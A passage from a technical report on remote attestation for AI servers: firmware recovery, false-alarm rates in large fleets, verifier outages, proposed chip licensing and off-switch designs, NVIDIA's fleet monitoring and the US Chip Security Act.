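| A successful attack on the running firmware must not by itself make the firmware unrecoverable. | Required |
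| A root of trust for recovery, or code that it vouches for, must carry out the recovery. | Required |
| The device must be able to obtain an authentic firmware image and must protect any copy it stores. | Required |
| The device must check the signature of a downloaded image before restoring it. | Required |
| The recovery code and image should have protection independent of the running firmware. | Recommended |
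| The process should prevent unauthorised recovery to an older version with a known weakness. | Recommended |
| Administrators should be able to force a recovery, and the device should log and report it. | Recommended |
| The device may recover without human approval, or ask for it first. | Optional |

NIST released the final guidelines in May 2018, also covering protection, detection and recovery, though individual requirements may differ from the draft.

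A recovery can bring back the flaw that made it necessary. *Firmware Resiliency* (Yao and Zimmer, 2020) describes recovery as a kind of update that returns a system to an old state. Regenscheid warns that the version named in the recovery policy may be the one the attacker exploited, which could start a cycle of attack and recovery. Microchip's documentation, *Mutable Code/Data Recovery*, mentions a limited backup image for starting an update to full firmware. Such an image could be simpler to protect than a complete old version, but the system still has to obtain a version without the flaw.

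Settings, such as whether the debugging port is open, need recovery too. A device must not use a policy stored among its own settings to recover those same settings, since an attacker may have changed the policy. As one alternative, the draft suggests a fixed order in which the device tries the last known good settings, then an earlier saved copy, then a remote copy, and finally the factory defaults. A device may count settings as "known good" because it restarted successfully with them, but this test is too weak for attestation, since a machine with malicious settings may also restart successfully.

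Recovery also destroys evidence if it overwrites the altered firmware, so the draft recommends saving a copy first where practical. Evidence in an AI server's TEE is harder to save, because the host can't read the protected memory and cutting the power erases it. An operator who needs to know what happened may prefer to isolate the machine and collect what evidence it can before cutting the power, but only if the weights can't leave the machine in the meantime.

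Fully automatic recovery is faster when an attack affects thousands of machines, but manual recovery ensures that an administrator learns of the problem and can investigate. Spina and colleagues require operators of large fleets to document which steps they automate. Operators could sensibly let a machine reinstall its software automatically after a failed update, but require a person's approval after an unexplained change to firmware.

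For the altered server in the opening story, recovery could go like this:

1. The key-release service latches the FAIL against the server's chip identity.
2. An investigator saves the altered firmware and finds out how it got there.
3. The developer raises the minimum version if the old firmware had a flaw.
4. The root of trust for recovery installs an approved version and restores the settings.
5. The server restarts and goes through a complete attestation with a new nonce.
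6. The developer reviews the result and clears the FAIL, and the service releases the key.

A power failure during step 4 shouldn't leave the server permanently unusable. The draft requires the code that verifies updates to remain usable, or to be recoverable at the next restart, even if the power fails while it is writing its own replacement.

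## False alarms, outages and testing

The server in the opening story had been altered, so its FAIL result was correct. But many failures happen without an intruder, and an operator who treats every failure as an attack will stop a lot of legitimate work.

### How honest servers fail

A firmware update can reach a server before its reference value reaches the verifier. In *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a prospective buyer of an H200 GPU points out that NVIDIA's reference-value service had no file for one version of the start-up firmware. A GPU with that version could be unable to pass attestation even if nothing were wrong with it.

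Certificates expire on dates set years earlier. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users to install newer firmware if the certificate for their version's reference values has expired, and to find a replacement GPU if the GPU's own certificate has expired.

Repairs also cause attestation failures. A new network card doesn't match the machine's stored policy, so Google updates its hardware records after part swaps and generates a new policy from them. On some GPUs, measurements changed when a repair disabled a memory channel. NVIDIA fixed this in driver version 550.127.05 and published an advisory that customers can show their security teams to confirm that the failure has a known cause.

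Intel's sample token is valid for 300 seconds, so a relying party whose clock runs more than five minutes fast would reject every new token as expired. A clock that gains one second a day would be five minutes fast after 300 days. A slow clock lets expired tokens through.

Attestation can fail for administrative reasons. NVIDIA announced that its attestation services would require an access key from 15 August 2025. A customer who missed the notice could lose attestation even if none of its servers had changed.

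The verifier's error messages can help to separate these cases, but they need careful reading. NVIDIA's remote service returns an error code with an empty result, and the edition of NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* for its Python software explains the codes. Four of them call for quite different responses:

| Code | Meaning | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| 5001 | The service couldn't query the certificate's status. | Treat it as an outage. |
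| 5002 | The certificate is revoked. | Stop the server. |
| 5009 | No reference file exists for this version. | Withhold the key and ask NVIDIA about the version. |
| 4011 | A certificate has expired. | Withhold the key and find out which certificate. |

If an enforcement point treated every code in the 5000s as a problem on NVIDIA's side, it would give a revoked GPU a grace period. Code 5009 is ambiguous because it would appear whether an engineer had updated too early or an intruder had installed unknown firmware.

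### Three outages

Phala runs confidential virtual machines for customers. Its *2025-08-29 prod6 attestation generation failure* (2025) gives a timeline of a failure on one of its production servers. At 23:43 UTC, the Intel service that produces signed evidence on that server stopped working after a network fault. For 201 minutes, no virtual machine there could get attestation and no new one could launch. Phala had no alarm on the service and learned of the failure from a customer 71 minutes after it began. Restarting the service fixed the problem.

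If the customers had used a dead man's switch that cut off access after two minutes without a report, all their virtual machines on that server would have lost access by about 23:46, more than an hour before anyone at Phala knew of a problem. An enforcement point could not have distinguished this failure from an intruder blocking the reports.

The data that verifiers depend on can also expire. In *Azure THIM has expired*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Curtis (2025) reported that a company's services couldn't start because Microsoft's cloud was serving an expired 2023 copy of Intel's list of acceptable firmware versions. This is one customer's account, and Curtis doesn't say how long the problem lasted.

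The largest of the three cases involved Chromecasts, small devices that play video and music from a phone. The phone checks a Chromecast's certificate chain before trusting it, though the Chromecast doesn't attest its software the way an AI server does. In March 2025, second-generation Chromecasts and Chromecast Audio devices began showing an "untrusted device" error. Google (2025) said it had found the cause but didn't name it. *Chromecast chaos* (Cluley, 2025) describes a certificate problem, and users on Google's forum traced it to an intermediate certificate that had expired on 9 March after ten years. On 17 March, Google said most devices were fixed.

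Owners who had tried a factory reset had to wait longer, because reset devices also failed during setup. The app update they needed didn't reach everyone until 20 March. Redeploying during Phala's outage posed a similar risk. Virtual machines that were already running could presumably have continued, but redeploying them would have replaced them with ones that couldn't start. Before redeploying after a failure, an operator should check that some other machine can still pass attestation.

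### One error in a million

Rare errors become frequent on a large fleet. Suppose a company has 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each, and every GPU reports once a minute:

1,000 × 8 × 1,440 = 11,520,000 reports a day

If one report in a million fails when nothing is wrong, about 11.5 fail each day, or one every two hours. Under Spina and colleagues' rules, one failed GPU fails the whole server, so the company loses about 11.5 servers a day to false alarms. This error rate is hypothetical, but a company could easily miss a rate like it in a trial. A single server would have a false stop about once every 87 days, so a week-long trial of five servers would probably have none.

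The company could wait for two consecutive failures from the same GPU before stopping a server. If the errors are independent, the chance of two in a row is one in a trillion, and the fleet would have a false stop about once in 238 years. However, the worst-case time to detect a real intruder would rise from 60 seconds to 120.

Errors are often not independent, however. With q as the chance that the next report also fails after a false failure,

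false stops per day = 11.52 × q

| q | False stops on the whole fleet |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million (independent errors) | One in 238 years |
| 1 in 100 | One every nine days |
| 1 in 2 | Almost six a day |
| 1 (the cause persists) | 11.5 a day |

Retrying will probably fix a failure caused by a message damaged on the network, but not one caused by a missing reference value. If the company updates every server to firmware that has no reference value, 8,000 GPUs will fail attestation and fail again a minute later, so waiting for a second failure only delays the mass shutdown by a minute.

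Repeating a failed check before acting on it suits timeouts and damaged messages, but not correctly signed evidence of an unapproved measurement. A hash in a register doesn't change by chance, and an intruder could restore the original files before the second check. NVIDIA's tools retry after a network error and give up if it persists. After a mismatch, NVIDIA advises the user to reset the GPU, reload the driver and run attestation again. An operator should save the failed report before the reset, which may remove traces of an intrusion.

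### A training job on many servers

A fleet that serves a chatbot could run almost normally with 11.5 short interruptions a day. Training is more sensitive because the servers depend on each other's results at every step, so one false stop halts the whole job.

With the same error rate and no second check, a job on N servers has a probability of e^(−0.01152 × N) of running for a day without a false stop.

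| Servers in the job | Chance of a day without a false stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 100 | 32% |
| 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |

If each stop erases 15 minutes of the largest job's work and restarting takes another ten minutes, the job loses 4.8 hours a day, a fifth of its computing time.

Spare servers that have already passed attestation can shorten the restart. They don't recover work done since the last checkpoint, and they don't help if they run the same unapproved firmware as the server they replace. A spare that still has to attest can't join while the verifier is down.

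### The trigger as a target

A system that stops when attestation fails gives attackers a new way to stop it. Making a compromised server pass normally requires a stolen key or control of the verifier, but making good servers fail may only require damaging something that attestation depends on. For example, altering one character in a signed list of reference values invalidates the signature. The altered list can't be used to get malicious firmware approved, but every server that depends on that copy will fail attestation.

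| What the attacker blocks or damages | What stops |
|---|---|
| One server's reports | That server, and any training job it belongs to |
| The reference values for one firmware version | Every server with that version |
| The certificate-status service | Every server whose verifier insists on a current answer |
| The verifier | Every server that depends on it, once any grace period ends |

Confidential computing doesn't guarantee availability, and a hostile host could already switch the machine off, so the trigger gives the host little new power. It gives more to outsiders and to intruders who have access to one machine. For example, an intruder on one of 1,000 training servers could halt all of them by running a single unapproved program.

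When attestation failures rise during a software rollout, Google automatically stops the rollout and alerts its engineers, but the machines that failed still get no customer work. If reinstalling the software doesn't repair them, Google withdraws the update or sends out a corrected one. Keeping failed machines out of service is better than assuming that a mass failure is a mistake and ignoring it, because an attacker could then switch off the check by compromising enough machines.

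### What the safeguards cost

A second verifier helps if the first one is down, but somebody has to decide how many verifiers must agree. Suppose each verifier is unavailable 0.1% of the time, and their outages are independent.

| Rule | Time without a verdict each year | Verifiers an attacker must control for a false pass |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 8.8 hours | One |
| Two, either is enough | 32 seconds | One |
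| Two, both must pass the server | 17.5 hours | Two |
| Three, two must pass the server | 95 seconds | Two |

Two out of three looks best, though it means paying for three services and keeping three sets of policies consistent. The figures also hold only if the outages are independent. Three verifiers that all fetch their reference values from NVIDIA will fail together if that service is down, and more verifiers would not have helped Phala, where the fault was on the server that produced the evidence. Some shared dependencies are hard to see. GlobalSign's *OCSP Request Errors* (2026) reports that errors in the certificate authority's certificate-status service in April 2026 involved an outside content delivery network.

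Service contracts may not cover short interruptions. NVIDIA excludes interruptions of less than 15 minutes from its availability figures for cloud services. If those terms apply to attestation, a ten-minute outage could stop a fleet set to shut down after two minutes without attestation, and still not count as downtime.

Local copies remove some of these dependencies. Google keeps the signed policy on each machine for this reason. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a verifier that runs at the customer's own site and stores reference values and certificate statuses. But local copies go out of date, as Microsoft's copy of Intel's list did. An operator should therefore set an age limit for each copy and an alarm that goes off well before the copy reaches that limit.

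Staged updates prevent most failures with a shared cause. The operator first adds the new reference value to the list, then installs the firmware on perhaps ten of the 1,000 servers, waits for them to pass attestation, updates the rest, and finally removes the old value. A mistake then stops only ten servers, but a server with a flaw in its old firmware keeps passing until the old value is removed.

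That delay can be very long. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, verifiers can request new firmware requirements on the day Intel discloses a flaw, but the default data changes only 12 months later. The requirements disclosed on 12 August 2025 became the default on 12 August 2026. In *Act now*, written for the security company Fortanix, Beekman (2025) objected that a cloud provider could leave a published flaw unpatched for a year without customers being able to tell. Previously, the valid lists had been at most six weeks apart. In April 2025, Intel began publishing signed numbers that let a verifier distinguish newer lists from older ones, so a customer can now set a shorter deadline. This seems a sensible compromise, but only for customers whose verifiers check the number.

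Operators can't always avoid attestation failures by postponing or reversing updates. Phala (2026) scheduled six hours of maintenance on one node because outdated firmware would make its evidence fail verification and lead to temporary restrictions. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* rules out a return to firmware 1.7.1 or earlier on its Hopper server boards after an update to 1.8.0 or later. If the newer version has no reference value, operators have to get one before the boards can pass attestation.

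Revoking a certificate high in the chain can stop thousands of machines at once, so one person shouldn't be able to do it alone. An operator's verifier could compare each new revocation list with the fleet's latest evidence and count the machines that would fail. If that is more than, say, 1% of the fleet, three of five designated people would have to approve the list before it takes effect. A thief with a stolen key can keep using it while the approvers decide, and if three of the five are unreachable, the list can't take effect. The operator might therefore let one person block new work on the affected machines for an hour while the others respond.

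### NVIDIA's failure modes and acceptance tests

NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists six kinds of failure in its design for confidential containers:

- a missing launch setting
- evidence that doesn't match the approved values
- a GPU outside confidential mode
- missing or expired verification data
- a refused or failed key request
- a blocked attempt at administrator access.

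NVIDIA names the component that should detect each problem and the message the operator should see. For example, a refused key request should produce an error with the key's identifier and the policy version.

The appendix also sets out nine acceptance tests:

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Start an approved workload | It receives a harmless sample key, but only after attestation succeeds. |
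| Use an unapproved workload image, system image or runtime policy | No key |
| Change the launch settings or the GPU assignment | No key |
| Take the GPU out of confidential mode | Launch, attestation or key release fails closed. |
| Use expired or missing verification data | Attestation fails before the key is released. |
| Disconnect the key service, or have it refuse | The workload fails closed with a useful error message. |
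| Disable the model's key | Decryption fails at start-up. |
| Try to open a command shell, attach a debugger or copy the memory | The attempt fails, or an emergency procedure controls it without exposing the model. |
| Replace the model or the key | The new one works and the old one doesn't. |

NVIDIA also specifies which records to keep from each test. They matter because a refusal alone is weak evidence that the attestation check works. A server with a broken network cable doesn't get a key either, and a tester could record that as a success. The tester should confirm that the approved workload still passes immediately before and after each refusal, and that the error message identifies the change the tester made.

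The tests mainly check whether a workload can start. None sets a time limit for stopping a running model or checks what happens when a thousand honest servers fail at once.

### A fuller test

An operator that relies on attestation for shutdown should add tests of running systems. The time limits below come from the examples in earlier sections, which use reports every 60 seconds and credentials that last 180 seconds.

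| Test | What the tester does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Altered image | Changes one file in an approved image and restarts the server | The server gets no key, and the record identifies the image. |
| Old firmware | Installs a genuine release below the minimum version | The server gets no key, although the vendor's signature is valid. |
| Missing evidence | Leaves out one GPU's report, then blocks all reports from a running server | The incomplete set fails; the silent server pauses within 120 seconds. |
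| Unreachable verifier | Cuts the connection while one server is working and another is restarting | The working server continues with restrictions until its limit; the restarting one gets no key. |
| Timed stop | Causes a FAIL in the middle of a long job | All work that depends on the credential ends within 240 seconds, plus processing time. |
| Honest update | Sends approved firmware through the normal process | No server stops. |

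The test with one missing GPU report can expose a configuration error. Spina and colleagues' framework lets an operator make GPU attestation optional, so that a server with no GPU can still pass. If the operator chose this setting for a server that should have GPUs, the server might pass even with all its GPUs removed from the evidence.

For the timed stop, the tester should make the change one second after a report, because that gives nearly the longest delay. The tester should keep timing until the GPU is idle and the last outgoing connection has closed, because a dashboard may show the server as stopped while an old connection is still carrying data.

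Tests of an unreachable verifier should include its return, when every waiting server requests attestation at once. After an outage of its identity service in February 2026, Microsoft had all its machines healthy by 04:20 UTC but restored traffic gradually until 06:05, according to its *Azure status history* (2026). An attestation service might also need to restore traffic gradually, which would keep healthy servers paused even though the verifier works.

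The operator can run most of these tests on a few servers with a sample key and a model that doesn't need protection. The operator should never add the altered image to the approved list, even for convenience, because somebody may forget to remove it. The tests are worth repeating after every change to the firmware, the policy or the verifier.

Some drills should come without warning and involve the people who would handle a real failure. At Phala, engineers took 99 minutes after acknowledging the problem to find the stopped service, then less than 20 minutes to restart it. A drill can show whether the staff on duty know where to look, and whether the people authorised to clear a FAIL answer their phones at night.

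## Chips that stop without renewed authorisation

The customer in the opening story physically holds the server, so it can disconnect a watchdog on the circuit board and leave the power on. An operating licence moves enforcement into the AI chip, which stops when its signed allowance runs out, even if the model's weights are already in its memory.

The detailed designs for such AI chips are still proposals. James Petrie, who studies how governments could control AI through the chips it needs, has published two of them. NVIDIA says its GPUs contain no such mechanism, although it now requires some customers to run software that attests its chips and helps locate them.

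### From a nonce to an allowance

As Petrie explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), permission to compute is renewed in a cycle:

1. The chip powers on with an allowance of zero, so it can't do useful work.
2. It generates a nonce, which the owner's software sends to the authoriser.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with its private key.
4. The chip checks the signature with the authoriser's public key, and checks that the licence matches the nonce.
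5. If both are correct, the chip adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
6. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the chip halts.

The owner can't use a licence twice, because the chip expects a different nonce the next time.

The allowance works as a dead man's switch, in that a smuggled chip would stop because no licence arrived. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send a stop command to a chip that is in an unknown place, has no internet connection and may be shielded.

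Petrie's chips halt completely. A designer could instead let an unlicensed chip continue at, say, 5% of its normal speed. This would cause less disruption for an honest owner whose licence is late, but someone with 10,000 stolen chips would still have the computing power of 500 licensed ones.

### What makes a licence an attestation trigger

Petrie leaves open how the authoriser decides whether to sign, and suggests national regulators or the members of an international agreement for the role.

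A licence becomes an attestation trigger only if the authoriser requires valid attestation evidence, not just payment, before signing it. The server would send this evidence with its licence request. Without a PASS, the chip would get no new licence and would stop once it had used up its remaining allowance.

The evidence also has to include the nonce from the licence request, to rule out evidence relayed from a healthy server. The hardware that signs the evidence should read the nonce directly from the licensing circuit, because the customer may control any software that carries the nonce between them.

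How quickly a chip stops after a failed check depends on the size of its allowance. Suppose each renewal tops the allowance up to a fixed limit, and somebody alters the server just after a renewal. The server fails the next check but keeps running until it uses up the remaining allowance. A larger allowance protects honest owners from outages, but it also lets an altered server run for longer.

| Renewal | Allowance after each renewal | Longest run after an alteration | Outage that every running chip can survive |
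|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 2 hours | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Every 12 hours | 1 day | 1 day | 12 hours |
| Every day | 3 days | 3 days | 2 days |
| Every day | 7 days | 7 days | 6 days |

In Petrie's design, each licence adds to the chip's existing allowance, so the authoriser would have to limit how much a chip can accumulate, as with the authenticated watchdog's tickets.

Even the fastest of these takes much longer than the four or five minutes in the earlier example of expiring credentials. A licence is therefore a poor defence against an intruder who can copy the weights in 80 seconds. It is much better suited to stopping a training run that takes weeks, which the owner could otherwise continue after losing every key and credential.

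Requiring attestation also brings in its weaknesses. Someone with a stolen attestation key could send forged evidence and get a genuine licence in return.

### The firmware design

An earlier proposal, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024), aimed for the simplest version that existing chips could run. It builds on "offline licensing", an idea from reports by Aarne and colleagues and by Kulp and colleagues.

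A licence here is a small signed file containing a number of clock cycles, the identity of one chip, and a licence number. Petrie's sample licence grants 10^15 cycles. A chip running at an assumed two billion cycles a second would use them up in just under six days.

Before accepting a licence, the firmware checks that the licence names the right chip, has a higher number than any used before, sets a sensible allowance, and carries the regulator's signature. The firmware then records the number permanently and starts counting down the allowance.

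This version normally needs no nonce, so an owner can load several licences in advance. A chip with spare licences can continue through a long outage or restart without contacting anyone, although it loses the unused part of its current licence when the power goes off.

The same feature lets an owner hoard licences. If a regulator stopped issuing them in an emergency, an owner with ten spare six-day licences could keep running a chip for about two months. Petrie proposes using attestation to address this. Before issuing more licences, the regulator could demand signed evidence that the chip has used its earlier ones. He also wants evidence that the chip can no longer load old firmware that lacks the licensing check.

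Chips would then need to pass attestation to keep operating, but the attestation would cover only the licensing mechanism. A chip could pass while training a forbidden model or running a model with its safety filters removed. The regulator would also have to demand evidence about the software and the model.

Recording used licences is difficult because an owner who could restore an earlier copy of the record could reuse an old licence. Petrie suggests using spare electronic fuses, which a chip can burn but never restore. He guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them left. If a chip has 100 fuses and burns one for each licence, each licence must last about 18 days for the chip to work for five years. An owner who failed a check could then keep using the chip for up to about 18 days.

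If the chip has no suitable memory, Petrie's fallback is a request containing random data (a nonce) at each start-up.

The main advantage of the firmware design is that it could be ready soon. Petrie estimated that a trial version would take three months, a more robust one six months, and deployment on chips in use perhaps a year. The chips would need verified firmware, protection against rollback and secure memory. Based on public documents, he thought NVIDIA's H100 appears to have all three, but he could not tell how much of the secure memory is free.

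The design's main weakness is that a single piece of firmware controls whether the chip keeps running. Petrie acknowledges that a physical attack on the hardware could defeat it, but thinks such attacks might be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips. Anyone with the manufacturer's firmware-signing key could also issue firmware without the authorisation check.

### Thousands of security blocks

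The 2025 proposal replaces the single check with thousands of small circuits, called "security blocks", spread across the chip. Each block goes through the licence cycle independently, with its own random number generator, signature checker and allowance. It also performs a small function that the chip needs to work, such as adding numbers or routing data.

If a block has no allowance, it stops working and the computation goes wrong. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie points out that this reverses the usual position in computer security, where an attacker has to succeed only once.

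A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors a gate that makes 36,000, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for a whole block. For 10,000 blocks,

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the blocks would add about 0.5%, not counting the circuits that carry nonces and licences around the chip.

In the main version, a block stores only the authoriser's public key, built into its wiring, so somebody who took the chip apart and read every transistor would learn nothing secret. Attestation lacks this advantage because it depends on a private key inside the chip.

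Petrie also suggests adding blocks of other types, in case the main type has an unknown flaw. One type uses a permanent counter instead of random numbers. Another uses a secret key shared with the authoriser, which would help if quantum computers broke the usual signatures. A third uses a long list of secret bits and no cryptography. Blocks of the last two types hold secrets that could be stolen, so he would give each block a different one.

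The main version is secure only if a nonce never repeats. To show that a repeat is unlikely, Petrie estimates how many licences the authoriser might issue in five years for a million chips with 1,000 blocks each. His footnote gives 36 trillion, but its own factors multiply to a tenth of that:

1,000 blocks × 1,000,000 chips × 2 licences a day × 1,825 days = 3.65 trillion

The larger figure would be about right if each chip had 10,000 blocks. With 3.65 trillion old licences, the chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches one of them is about 1 in 10^26, not 1 in 10^25 as the paper states. The paper's conclusion holds with either figure, as long as the nonces are random.

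At the estimated two billion licences a day, the authoriser would have to produce about 23,000 signatures a second, or 230,000 with 10,000 blocks a chip. That is probably feasible, but the signing keys would be in constant use, which makes them harder to protect than a root key in a safe.

Nobody has built this design. Petrie says new hardware typically takes years to design and make, and longer to replace the chips already in use. The blocks could complicate a chip's layout, and a flaw in them could stop honest owners from using their chips. Security-conscious data centres may also object to regularly sending out nonces they can't interpret.

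| | Firmware design (2024) | Security blocks (2025, main version) |
|---|---|---|
| What enforces the licence | One piece of firmware | Thousands of separate circuits |
| What prevents reuse | A permanent record of used licences | A new nonce for each licence |
| Can the owner store spare licences? | Yes | No |
| What a restarted chip needs | A stored licence | New licences for its blocks |
| Where the authoriser's public key is | In the firmware, so an update can replace it | In the wiring, so nobody can replace it |
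| Could existing chips use it? | Possibly, after an update | No |

### Stolen keys, lost keys and lost connections

Anyone who stole the authoriser's private key could sign unlimited licences. If somebody destroyed every copy of the key, all the chips would eventually stop and nobody could restart them. Petrie proposes several defences against each threat.

| What goes wrong | Proposed replies | What remains |
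|---|---|---|
| Somebody steals the key | Require several parties to sign; keep keys in tamper-resistant signing devices; use different keys for different batches of chips | A chip with a wired-in key will accept the thief's licences for the rest of its life. |
| Somebody destroys the key | Keep encrypted backups in different places | Every backup is another thing to guard. |
| The connection to the authoriser fails | Issue licences that last for days; plan to carry messages by satellite or on storage devices | Dishonest owners also get those days. |

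Using a separate key for each batch of chips limits the damage if a key is stolen. If a million chips are divided into 20 equal batches, one stolen key unlocks 50,000 of them.

Longer licences help only chips that stay switched on. In the 2025 design, the allowance returns to zero whenever the power goes off, so a chip with six days left needs new licences after a restart. A power cut that also took down the data centre's internet connection could leave every chip there idle until somebody delivered licences another way.

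Sharing the signing power has a cost that is easy to miss. Suppose the chip accepts a licence only if k of n parties sign it. A thief then has to compromise k of them, but the chips stop if

n − k + 1

parties lose their keys or refuse to sign.

| Signatures required | Parties a thief must compromise | Parties that can stop the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
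| 4 of 6 | 4 | 3 |

With three parties, requiring all three signatures protects best against key theft, but it lets any one party shut down the chips. Petrie (2024) mentions requiring two-thirds of the signatures as one possibility. With six parties, a thief would then need four keys, and any three parties acting together could stop the chips.

### The dispute over kill switches

A chip stops whether the party that refuses to sign has a good reason, such as a failed attestation, or a bad one, such as pressuring a commercial rival. Much of the opposition to what critics call a kill switch comes from the possibility of refusal for a bad reason.

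In 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China accused NVIDIA of building kill switches and extensive tracking into its chips, according to heise online's *Nvidia's response to China*. The accusation concerned the H20, a version of NVIDIA's H100 for the Chinese market. Regulators also summoned NVIDIA executives to explain possible "tracking and positioning" functions, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports.

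NVIDIA denied the accusation and went further, arguing that nobody should build such controls. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* makes three main points:

- A kill switch is a single point of failure that hostile attackers could find and use.
- The Clipper Chip, a US encryption chip of 1993 with built-in government access, had basic flaws and undermined users' trust.
- A buyer shouldn't have to depend on the seller's goodwill. NVIDIA compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

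The company adds that its GPUs are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, where a sudden stop could endanger people. It accepts features such as remote phone wiping because they are optional and the user controls them.

NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this dispute, but parts of its case are convincing. It is right that there would be a single point of failure, though in Petrie's 2025 design this would be the authoriser and its keys more than the chip. The Clipper Chip is a less exact precedent, because it gave the government access to private messages, whereas a licence controls only whether a chip runs. It still shows why outsiders would need to inspect the design, and Petrie agrees that trust in the blocks would depend on a detailed investigation of how they are designed and made.

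The parking-brake comparison is harder to answer, because a circuit cannot distinguish a justified refusal from an abusive one. Petrie proposes dividing the decision among independent parties, possibly including several countries. Long licences would also help, since an owner with 30 days of allowance left has time to appeal to a court, but they would give the same 30 days to an owner who is training a forbidden model.

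The Chinese regulators' concern is reasonable even if the accusation about the H20 is false. A company whose chips needed licences from the US government could lose the use of its data centre during a diplomatic dispute. The company also can't easily check NVIDIA's denial, because most of the firmware in NVIDIA's GPUs is closed.

Petrie argues for a switch partly because advanced AI needs large numbers of chips, many of which end up in places with little oversight. If a laboratory discovered that a common way of training AI produced systems that sought power and could design biological weapons, governments might need to act within days to stop others from using that method. Export controls can't do this because they don't affect chips already delivered. Licences could also make trade easier, because a government that could later stop the chips might allow sales to buyers it would otherwise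 refuse.

Whether this justifies a switch depends mainly on how likely such an emergency is and whether the keyholders would act responsibly. Petrie would not leave the decision to chip manufacturers, because they would have commercial reasons not to refuse a licence.

### Fleet Intelligence and location checks

NVIDIA's approach is to monitor chips without stopping them. When it presented its fleet-monitoring software in December 2025, it said its GPUs had no remote shutdown mechanism or built-in physical trackers, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). The software, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026.

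The customer installs a small program, called the agent, on each server. NVIDIA describes the agent as read-only, meaning it collects data about the machine but doesn't change its settings. The agent also sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's attestation service, daily or on demand, and the results appear on a dashboard.

NVIDIA's monitoring software was optional at first. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that this made it a weak defence against smuggling, because an operator could decline to use it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that in November 2026 NVIDIA began requiring the software for cloud companies in the region that wanted to become official partners.

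On 30 November it extended the requirement to all neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software already monitored more than 100,000 GPUs and that NVIDIA will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

The software estimates a GPU's location partly from network delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives five milliseconds after the request can't have come from more than 500 kilometres away. If the request came from Singapore, this would rule out mainland China. A slow reply is less informative because either distance or network congestion could have caused the delay.

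The location estimate also depends on what sends the reply. The agent runs on a server that the customer controls, so a quick reply is good evidence only if the GPU itself signed it. The "compute zone", another location field, is just a label. NVIDIA's *Inventory* explains that the customer's agent supplies it and the dashboard uses it to group machines.

NVIDIA hasn't said when the new requirement begins or how it will verify locations during government audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

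Attestation could expose fake servers that pass a visual inspection. Exame reports that US prosecutors accuse one smuggling ring of using replica servers to fool inspectors. A replica has no genuine GPU to sign the verifier's nonce. But Fleet Intelligence attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. This gap is significant because investigators have traced H100s, among other chips, along smuggling routes in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware.

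### What follows a failed check

NVIDIA's published description includes no mechanism for stopping a GPU after a failed check. The *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* says that critical alerts mark a machine as "Unhealthy", but it lists security alerts among the non-critical ones, which don't affect a machine's health status. The operator can have alerts sent by email, to a chat channel or to another program, and can mute a type of alert for the whole fleet.

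An operator could build its own trigger by sending the alerts to a program that removes the machine from the job scheduler, but a smuggler would have no reason to do so. Even with the trigger, an altered GPU might keep working for up to 24 hours before the alert if checks run daily.

TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA has disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties for customers who fail to comply with the guidelines. The company can still refuse to do business with them. NVIDIA put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under investigation over suspected smuggling, on a no-sale list after some of its inspections were blocked, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

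A no-sale list withholds future chips but leaves the customer's existing ones running. It has little effect on a buyer who never dealt with NVIDIA. At the hearing, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the smuggled chips came "from our customers' customers' customer". Under a licensing scheme, those chips would stop working unless somebody obtained licences for them.

### The Chip Security Act and related rules

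US lawmakers argue that export controls are failing because nobody knows where chips go after they are sold. NVIDIA's Jensen Huang gave them some support on 3 December 2026, when he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smuggling was taking place (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that NVIDIA had complied with the law.

Members of both parties see this as a matter of national security. In her opening statement, Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to China's military using American AI technology against the United States (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argues that China's AI depends heavily on American chips, including smuggled ones (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel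 passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*).

Their main technical proposal is the Chip Security Act. The version introduced in May 2025 would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export (TechRadar, *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*). Exporters would also have to report violations, such as disabled tracking, to the department.

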